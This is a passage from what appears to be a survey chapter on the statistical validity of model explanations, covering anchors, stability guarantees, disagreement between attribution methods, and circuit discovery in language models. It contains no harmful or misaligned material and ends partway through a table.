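Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, offer a different kind of guarantee. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and nearly always leads to the same prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the input. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. An anchor's precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other words change at random. The rule qualifies if

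$$P\bigl(\text{precision}\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

where Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Their algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds conditions, and samples altered texts until it is confident enough about the precision. Among the rules that qualify, it looks for the one with the highest coverage, meaning the share of altered inputs to which the rule applies.

Anchors identify what is sufficient for a prediction. In the film review, "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" are each an anchor under random deletions, because the label stays positive whichever other adjectives are missing. The label also stays positive when any one of the three is deleted, so a person who reads anchors as necessary words will be wrong about all of them.

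A rule's precision also needs to be compared with that of the empty rule. Seven of the eight combinations of adjectives give a positive label, so the empty rule already has a precision of 87.5% if all combinations are equally likely. A rule with 95% precision would improve on that by only 7.5 percentage points.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three models each. When an anchor applied to a new case, it predicted the model's output correctly 93% to 99.7% of the time on average. LIME explanations, applied to every new case, were right 66% to 81% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases. In a study with 26 students, participants who had seen one anchor for an income model predicted its output for 43% of new cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases and were right 68%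 of the time.

Anchors become less useful near the point where a prediction would flip. In one case, the model gave a person a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor listed nine of that person's twelve characteristics. The rule was valid but applied to hardly anyone else.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution of altered inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues describe an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted unrelated pictures over the parts outside the anchor. *GANchors* (2019) objects that the resulting images do not represent what the model saw in training. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the official software alters text differently from the original paper. A stated precision of 95% is therefore incomplete without the software version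 and settings.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a similar guarantee for any method that selects a set of important features. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to *r* randomly chosen features are added to the selected ones. In one example, a model recognised a loggerhead turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

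The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model or the image. Estimating the stability rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 samples. If the prediction never changes, 59 samples are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 5% of additions would change it:

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{or, with no changes,}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

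A guarantee that allows exceptions in 5% of cases can still permit many exceptions. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves 529,544 ways to add up to three more. About 26,000 of these could change the prediction without violating the guarantee. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) provides guarantees for text that allow no exceptions within a stated set of changes. Its method can also extend an anchor with the fewest extra words needed to obtain such a guarantee.

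For image models, Jin and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP selections were more stable than those of gradient methods, and all were more stable than random selections. For a language model, the differences were less clear. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because any selection would be perfectly stable for a model that assigns the same label to every image.

### Bad replacements

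Even with a valid formula, a test can mislead if the counterfactual distribution is bad. In an example from Burns and colleagues, the OSFT selected both an airship and a patch of empty sky in a photograph. Replacing the airship reduced the probability of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.05. Replacing the sky reduced it to 0.81, but only because the image generator had filled the patch with something unrealistic. Similarly, if a text generator produces broken sentences that always lower the score, even the word "a" will get the smallest possible p-value.

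Burns and colleagues recommend looking at the altered inputs, a step that exposed the error with the sky. They also suggest using a separate model to filter out unrealistic inputs. Checking by eye is easier for a photograph than for a row of correlated medical measurements.

Tests for whole datasets have more ways around the problem. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, object that randomization tests need a known or well-estimated distribution of features, which is hard to obtain for images and text. They instead train one model with the features being tested and another without them, then compare the models' errors on new data. *AICO* (2025) masks a feature across a test set and counts how often the feature had helped. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization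 Test*, keeps the randomization approach and uses a pretrained model for tabular data to test whether a feature carries information about an outcome. All three support population-level claims, whereas a claim about one refused applicant concerns a single application, which can't be split into training and test data.

### Tiny effects

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. If "gorgeous" raised the score by 0.001 and no replacement raised it as much, its p-value would be as small as if it had raised the score by 0.5. Using more replacements does not cause this problem in the IRT, because it only improves the estimate of how often a replacement matches the actual word's effect.

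In Teneggi and colleagues' version, the analyst can average the model's outputs for many random replacements before each comparison. As the averages become more precise, any positive effect eventually gets the smallest possible p-value. In the film review, the model's output is 0.97 with the original word, "gorgeous", and averages 0.96 with replacements that fit the rest of the review. With single replacements, the p-value was 0.31. With 50 averages of thousands of replacements each, it would be 0.0196, although the effect is still only 0.01. A report needs to state which comparison it used, because the test with single replacements compares "gorgeous" with individual substitutes, while the test with averages compares it with the average substitute.

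A large enough sample of a model's answers can also make a small effect statistically significant. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether changing a prompt shifts the distribution of a model's answers, to which the model's sampling contributes randomness. With 40,000 runs in each condition, a hint that raised the rate of an answer from 40% to 41% would usually be significant at the 5% level. The paper therefore reports the size of the shift alongside the p-value. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends effect sizes for the same reason.

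### Choosing the word after seeing the scores

Analysts often score every word and then test only the highest-scoring one. If they treat this as a single test, they ignore the other words that could have scored highest, and the chance of a false finding among 20 unimportant words is still 64%. Burns and colleagues call the resulting overestimate of importance the winner's curse.

Drawing new replacements solves only part of this problem. If "gorgeous" came first because of a few lucky draws, a new set will give an unbiased estimate of its average effect. But if it truly beats 97% of replacements, new draws will again give a p-value of about 0.03, even though at least one of 20 words will often rank that high by chance. The correction must therefore cover all 20 words, unless the analyst chose "gorgeous" before computing any scores.

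Another approach, selective inference, calculates p-values that account for how the tested part of the input was selected. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) uses it to test the part of a graph, such as a molecule, that an explanation method has highlighted. Its null hypothesis is that the highlighted and remaining parts have the same average feature values, so a small p-value is evidence that these averages differ. They could differ even if the model did not use the highlighted part.

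## Interpreting disagreement between attribution methods

A significance test examines one explanation at a time, but many analysts produce several explanations of the same prediction and then have to reconcile them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

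Nearly all of them (24) thought the scores could not be compared across methods. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

### Six measures of agreement

Suppose two methods explain a lender's approval score for one applicant. These scores are made up, and the ranks ignore the signs:

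| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | +0.40 | 1 | +0.25 | 2 |
| debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 |
| savings | +0.20 | 3 | −0.15 | 3 |
| age | +0.08 | 4 | +0.02 | 5 |
| loan length | −0.05 | 5 | −0.10 | 4 |

Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that the two methods have in common. With *k* = 3, both lists contain income, debt and savings, so feature agreement is 3/3, or 1. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only savings does, so rank agreement is 1/3.

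Sign agreement is 2/3 because the methods give savings different signs. Signed rank agreement is 0 because no feature has both the same position and the same sign in the two explanations. The last two measures apply to any features the user chooses. Over all five, the rank correlation is 0.80 (identical orders give 1 and reversed orders −1). Pairwise rank agreement is also 0.80, because 8 of the 10 pairs of features are in the same order. The same two explanations therefore score from 0 to 1, depending on the measure.

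Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods on four datasets and, by their count, eight models. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP. The other four are the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and three variants of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the distance between them. Some of the results were:

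| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | most pairs | rank agreement, top 11 words | below 0.1 |
| News articles | gradient, Gradient × Input | feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| News articles | LIME with the others | rank correlation | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles | KernelSHAP with the others | rank correlation | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME, KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
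| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but this summary hides the range. Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably.

The values also need to be compared with chance. The top eleven words are about a quarter of an average text in the news dataset, so two random orderings would share about 25% of their top words and have the same word in a given position about 2% of the time. A rank agreement just below 0.1 is therefore low but better than random. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, the study compared the top five. Two random orderings would share 71% of those on average and could not share fewer than 60%, so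 high feature agreement there is little evidence that the methods agree.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory, was newer, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure is that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This refers to 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work.

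*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a developer could also abuse this freedom to choose by picking whichever explanation justifies an unfair decision. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the lender to name its method before computing any scores.

### Do the metrics agree?

One remedy is to score the competing explanations and keep the best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether common metrics are suitable for this. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and explained its predictions with four attribution methods. They also included an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the classifier.

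One metric deletes pixels from the highest-scoring down and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. If the explanation is good, confidence should fall quickly in this order and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are deleted first. Averaged over 10,000 images, the two deletion orders gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector ranked best when the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first, even though it contains no information about the classifier.

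Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranks the methods from image to image using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the rankings are identical on every image and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable, but a low α could also mean that different methods work better on different images.

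Comparing metrics on the same explanations avoids this ambiguity. For SHAP, scores from the highest-first metric had no correlation with those from a metric that deletes pixels one at a time. Scores from the two deletion orders had a correlation of 0.77, but it should be negative, since a good explanation should score high on one and low on the other. The classifier probably loses confidence easily on some images whichever pixels are deleted, so the score partly reflects the image rather than the explanation.

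Tomsett and colleagues present their results as a warning based on one model, not a general law. Later work, such as *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), examines which metrics are reliable. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still advise using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

Their survey also gives a reason to doubt that any single metric could be neutral. A metric called infidelity uses the attribution to predict how the output will respond to random changes in the input, and averages the squared error. For any chosen distribution of changes, a formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity, so choosing the distribution determines in advance which attribution will score best. To avoid this circularity, researchers can train a model on data in which a planted word reveals the label, confirm that the model uses the word, and check which methods rank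 it near the top. However, the result may not carry over to models without a planted word.

### Methods that answer different questions

The main reply to the disagreement problem is that the methods estimate different quantities, so their results should differ. Suppose a lender's risk score is three times the number of missed payments plus the number of open loans. An applicant has one missed payment and four open loans, while the average applicant has one missed payment and two open loans.

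| Method | Missed payments | Open loans | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | the effect of one more |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | 4 | the contribution compared with having none |
| Shapley value | 0 | 2 | the contribution compared with the average applicant |

The gradient ranks missed payments first, and the other two methods rank open loans first. All six numbers are exact. Some researchers propose averaging the methods to settle disagreements. Here that would give 2 for missed payments and 2.3 for open loans, neither of which is an answer to any of the three questions.

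Koenen and Wright similarly group methods for neural networks by whether they measure sensitivity, compare with a fixed reference (usually zero), compare with a reference the analyst chooses, or compare with the whole range of the data, as Shapley values do. Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this grouping. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which consistently agreed with each other.

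Koenen and Wright then trained networks on simulated data with known effects. For each feature, they measured how closely a method's scores followed the true effects across 1,000 test cases. When the inputs were centred on zero, most methods outside the sensitivity group followed the true effects closely and so largely agreed with one another. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

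However, correlation across cases ignores constant shifts. In the lender example, the Gradient × Input score is always exactly 3 higher than the Shapley value for missed payments and 2 higher for open loans, so the two methods correlate perfectly across applicants. They can still rank one applicant's features differently by absolute value. For someone with one missed payment and one open loan, Gradient × Input gives 3 and 1, ranking missed payments first, while the Shapley values are 0 and −1, ranking open loans first. Agreement in the simulations therefore does not guarantee agreement about one person. The simulated data also had no correlated features and no interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

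Sarpong and Commey draw the general conclusion that a disagreement tells an analyst about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same assumptions. They propose checking these in order:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, and divide the input into the same units?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same rule for absent features?
3. How large is each method's sampling error, judged against a much longer run?

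Only a difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement. The first check is easy to skip. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. That could be a real conflict, but it would also happen if one tool explained the probability of denial and the other the probability of approval, since this reverses the sign of every attribution.

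### What remains after matching

Some disagreements remain after all three checks. Müller and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME the same all-zero baseline and still found that analysts cannot expect consistent explanations across methods. The pairs of methods that disagreed most also varied between models trained on the same data. Müller and colleagues ranked the pairs but did not report how far apart the methods were with the shared baseline, so their comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement a shared baseline removes.

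A small example shows why a shared baseline is not enough. Suppose a lender's model gives a risk of 0.3 to an applicant with a clean record. A bankruptcy raises it to 0.7, and so do unpaid bills, but having both raises it no further. A short time in the current job always adds 0.1. An applicant with all three has a risk of 0.8. Now compare the effect of removing each item alone with its Shapley value:

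| Item | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| bankruptcy | 0 | 0.2 |
| unpaid bills | 0 | 0.2 |
| short time in job | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two methods rank the items in opposite orders only because they combine the results of the same eight runs differently. They use the same output, units and replacement rule, and neither has sampling error. The disagreement is useful because it shows that the bankruptcy and the unpaid bills are backups for each other. It also extends the different-quantities reply, since "the most important item" is ambiguous until the analyst says how to combine the runs. If two methods also combined the runs in the same way, they would compute the same number, and any remaining difference would be sampling error or a software fault.

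*GRANITE* (2026) identifies interactions and correlated features as the two main sources of disagreement. It divides the possible inputs into regions where these have little influence, and the methods agree more closely within each region. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a related idea for text summaries by explaining a document in segments. Such divisions can make explanations easier to reconcile, but a regional score describes the model only within that region. If an applicant wants to know what would happen after a large change in income, the score may not apply because the change could move them outside the region.

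### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even when several methods agree, people may draw the wrong conclusion from their scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's approval score.

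The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

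The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the range in question, and the baseline must include some of those values. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways being compared within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally satisfy the second condition.

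Now consider any rule for deciding between "rises" and "falls" from the attribution scores alone. Its specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when that is true, each taken for the worst-case model in the set. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

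The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. With one feature, it takes only a few numbers. An applicant earns €50,000, and the baseline consists of two reference applicants who earn €20,000 and €80,000. Two models give these approval scores:

| Income (thousand €) | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
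| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In both models, the attribution for income is 0.50 minus the baseline average of 0.30, or +0.20. A small raise helps the applicant under the first model and hurts the applicant under the second. The attribution correctly compares the applicant with the baseline, but it does not show how a small raise would affect the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the mistake. Researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results, but a score of zero does not justify that conclusion.

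The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline and can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP could still do well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They found the true answers by moving features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

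The most dependable alternative is to rerun the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature. Testing *n* random values gives no false alarms and detects such a change with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% probability. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

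The theorem is about what a reader can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but in the construction behind it, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score.

### Keeping only what is agreed

A cautious analyst could report only the statements on which all explanations agree. In the five-feature example, both methods rank income and debt above savings, and savings above age and loan length. They disagree about the order of income and debt and the order of age and loan length, so the analyst would leave those two pairs unranked. The result is a partial order that keeps eight of the ten pairwise comparisons.

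*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea across models instead of methods. It keeps a statement only if it holds in every model whose error is below a chosen limit. One illustration uses five neural networks trained on simulated data in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, had exactly symmetrical roles. Four networks ranked *x*₂ higher for the input being explained, and so did the average of all five, which scored *x*₂ at 4.65 and *x*₁ at 3.90. The fifth network ranked *x*₁ higher and had the second-lowest error. The partial order correctly leaves *x*₁ and *x*₂ unranked relative to each other and places both above the remaining features.

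Five networks are only a sample of the good ones, and another might contradict what they agree on. For some simpler models, including additive models and kernel ridge regression, Laberge and colleagues can check agreement across the whole set of good models. Their method also handles random forests.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, whereas in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues it refers to the sum of the scores. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked to keep the rest stable, which suits claims about the data better than claims about one deployed model.

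Consensus among models can also be wrong. In the simulation by Laberge and colleagues, all five networks underestimated the output for the chosen input, predicting values between 9.05 and 10.05 when the true value was about 10.36. Their agreement about the features could contain a shared error too, since they were trained on the same data.

Attribution methods can share errors, so agreement between them doesn't confirm that they are right. For the applicant who earns €50,000, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the same two reference incomes both give income an attribution of +0.20 under the second model. An auditor who took this agreement as confirmation would tell the applicant that earning more would help. But rerunning the model once with an income of €55,000 would show the approval score falling from 0.50 to 0.45.

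## Claims about internal components and circuits

An analyst can also rerun a model to test its internal parts, by changing an activation instead of an input such as income.

Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to" and continues with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and often use it to try out new methods. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability of "Anna" minus the probability of "Ben" on this prompt, *x*. Activation patching also needs a second prompt, *x*′, which could be the same sentence with "Carl gave" in place of "Ben gave". Replacing the activation *a* of one component *c*, such as an attention head, with its value from the second prompt gives the component's effect:

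$$\Delta_c(x,x')=M\bigl(x\mid a_c\leftarrow a_c(x')\bigr)-M(x)$$

If *M* is 0.70 in the normal run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is −0.25. Like the effect of deleting a word, this number is exact for this prompt and this replacement. The formula also applies to an edge, which is a connection between two components. The analyst then changes only what the second component receives from the first.

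An exact effect of this kind justifies a claim at the top level of the causal ladder, a counterfactual claim about one output. But researchers usually want to know which set of edges, called a circuit, carries out a behaviour.

### From single effects to a circuit

Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Patching each edge exactly takes 32,491 runs for one prompt and about 32 million for 1,000 prompts. Most methods for finding circuits therefore approximate the effects of patching, average them over many prompts, and select the edges with the highest scores.

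A common approximation is edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_e(x,x')=\bigl(a_e(x')-a_e(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

This method scores every edge with only two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. The estimate can be far off when the activation changes a lot. For example, if the gradient is 0.1 and the activation moves by 3, the estimate is 0.3, but the true effect is only 0.1 if the output stops responding once the activation has moved by 1. A refined version, EAP-IG, reduces this error by averaging gradients as Integrated Gradients does.

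The analyst then averages each edge's scores over the dataset and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) start with 30 edges and add more until some path connects the input to the output. A tiny difference in averages, such as 0.0101 versus 0.0100, can therefore determine which of two edges enters the circuit.

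### What the average leaves out

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

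The exact effects vary because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt, not because of measurement error. If an edge has an average effect of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, it may have an exact effect of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.35 on another. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average is only about 0.003, but the average is no better a guide to the effect on any one prompt, because the effects are as spread out as before. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of prompts have an effect below 0.10 or above 0.30.

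At least part of the additional variation in EAP's scores is error. An analyst who cares about one prompt can remove that error by using exact patching for the edge on that prompt, which takes a single run.

A circuit based on average effects can mislead about a single output in two ways. These made-up effects illustrate both, with the average over all prompts in the last column.

| Edge | Recipient named first (50% of prompts) | Recipient named second (45%) | Unusual wording (5%) | Average |
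|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A circuit of the top three edges contains A, B and D. It includes B for any prompt that names the recipient first, although B did nothing there, and leaves out C for prompts with unusual wording, where C mattered most. Both errors would remain even if the analyst knew all four averages exactly.

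*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass. The method starts with the attention heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it finds a small set of earlier contributions without which the head would no longer attend to the same word, then repeats the search for the heads that supplied those contributions.

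Franco and colleagues applied the method to indirect object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups based on wording. One attention head in GPT-2 helps move the correct name to the output under both name orders, but it receives different information in each. When the recipient is named second, four other heads mark that name as the second item of a pair. When the recipient is named first, this cue doesn't help, and the head uses more general signs of sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions of the signals suggestive because a language model wrote them.

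A circuit traced this way is closer to an instance-level explanation than an averaged circuit is, but the method selects signals by their effect on attention rather than on the answer. Removing a signal could change where a head attends without changing the output. Franco and colleagues found that removing some of the selected signals often affected performance on the task, but to attribute a particular answer to a particular signal, an auditor still needs to remove that signal on that prompt and check whether the answer changes.

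### How stable are averaged circuits?

Averaged circuits can vary a great deal, even as descriptions of a whole task. Méloux and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, which makes new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They ran EAP-IG on each new dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index. The average index was 0.561 across eight combinations of model and task. For comparison, two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an index of 0.54.

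The average includes a perfect 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement (such as choosing "is" or "are"), where the method found a circuit with only one edge. Without this case, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Only the single-edge circuit has an average above 0.8.

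Many of these circuits also reproduced the model poorly. When run in isolation, the circuits from resampled data gave a different prediction from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model. GPT-2 small on indirect object identification is more informative, because its circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of inputs. Their average index was 0.67.

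The researchers also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Five combinations went through all three tests:

| Model and task | Resampled data | New data | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
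| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

It is surprising that the first two columns differ so much, since resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs in the resampling test but only 15% with new data. The underlying datasets may have differed, so it is safer to compare the last two columns, which show that paraphrasing changed circuits about as much as new data did.

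Changing the method's settings sometimes produced circuits with almost no edges in common. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges, while combining scores by median instead of sum and using a different replacement rule gave a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. On indirect object identification, the circuit from a simpler scoring method had an index of 0.071 with the typical circuit, which corresponds to one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges. Both of these circuits were poor, disagreeing with the model on about 70% to 80% of inputs.

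Some parts of a circuit are much more stable than the whole. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, they obtained 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about one of those seven edges depends far less on the analyst's choices than a claim about a complete circuit.

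These results do not show that the right circuit is impossible to identify. According to the paper, limited data or poor approximations could cause the same instability, and better methods could fix both.

### Better scores and different phrasings

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced part of the instability by improving the approximation. EAP-IG moves the input from *x*′ to *x* in small steps, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation moved much further in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient *g* by the change in that step:

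$$\text{EAP-IG: }\;(a^K-a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\qquad\qquad\text{CEAP: }\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradients are 0.2 and 1.0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 0.6, which gives 0.60. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.28. The output changes by 0.28 if nothing else affects it and each gradient holds throughout its step.

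Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the higher score to the branch whose patching has the larger effect, while EAP-IG can get this order wrong. They also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each of their datasets and compared the resulting circuits. On GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Some of the instability in earlier circuits therefore came from errors in the scores.

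Circuits still depended on phrasing even with a better score. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that expressed the same task through different sentence templates. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

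They present this as the explanation for an earlier finding by Méloux and colleagues that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. But paraphrased prompts in that study produced an average index of 0.80, so the two papers' results differ. Two differences in design probably account for much of the gap. First, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and two datasets with a similar mix of templates can have similar averages even if circuits for individual prompts differ. Second, the two papers reworded prompts in different ways. The later paper's templates for subject-verb agreement include "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". The verb has to agree with the first noun in one and the second in the other, so these are different grammatical problems, not paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase this task.

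A third study, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), supports the idea that the kind of rewording matters. It examines models that rate texts. When the researchers reworded the instructions for one task, 200-edge circuits in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 75%, compared with 65 to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data. When they also renamed the prompt's field labels, the overlap in one set of results was only 39 to 56%, depending on circuit size. A claim that a circuit is stable under paraphrasing is therefore incomplete unless it describes what changed in the wording and whether the circuit is an average.

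### Extreme scores on single inputs

A circuit that reproduces a model well on average can score terribly on one prompt. The usual score compares how much the output changes between the two prompts in the full model, *Q*<sub>full</sub>, with how much it changes when only the circuit can respond, *Q*<sub>circuit</sub>. All other edges keep their activations from *x*′. The circuit's unfaithfulness is

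$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|$$

A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of 0. The denominator causes trouble when the full model barely responds to the change of prompt, as in these made-up cases:

| Full model | Circuit | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
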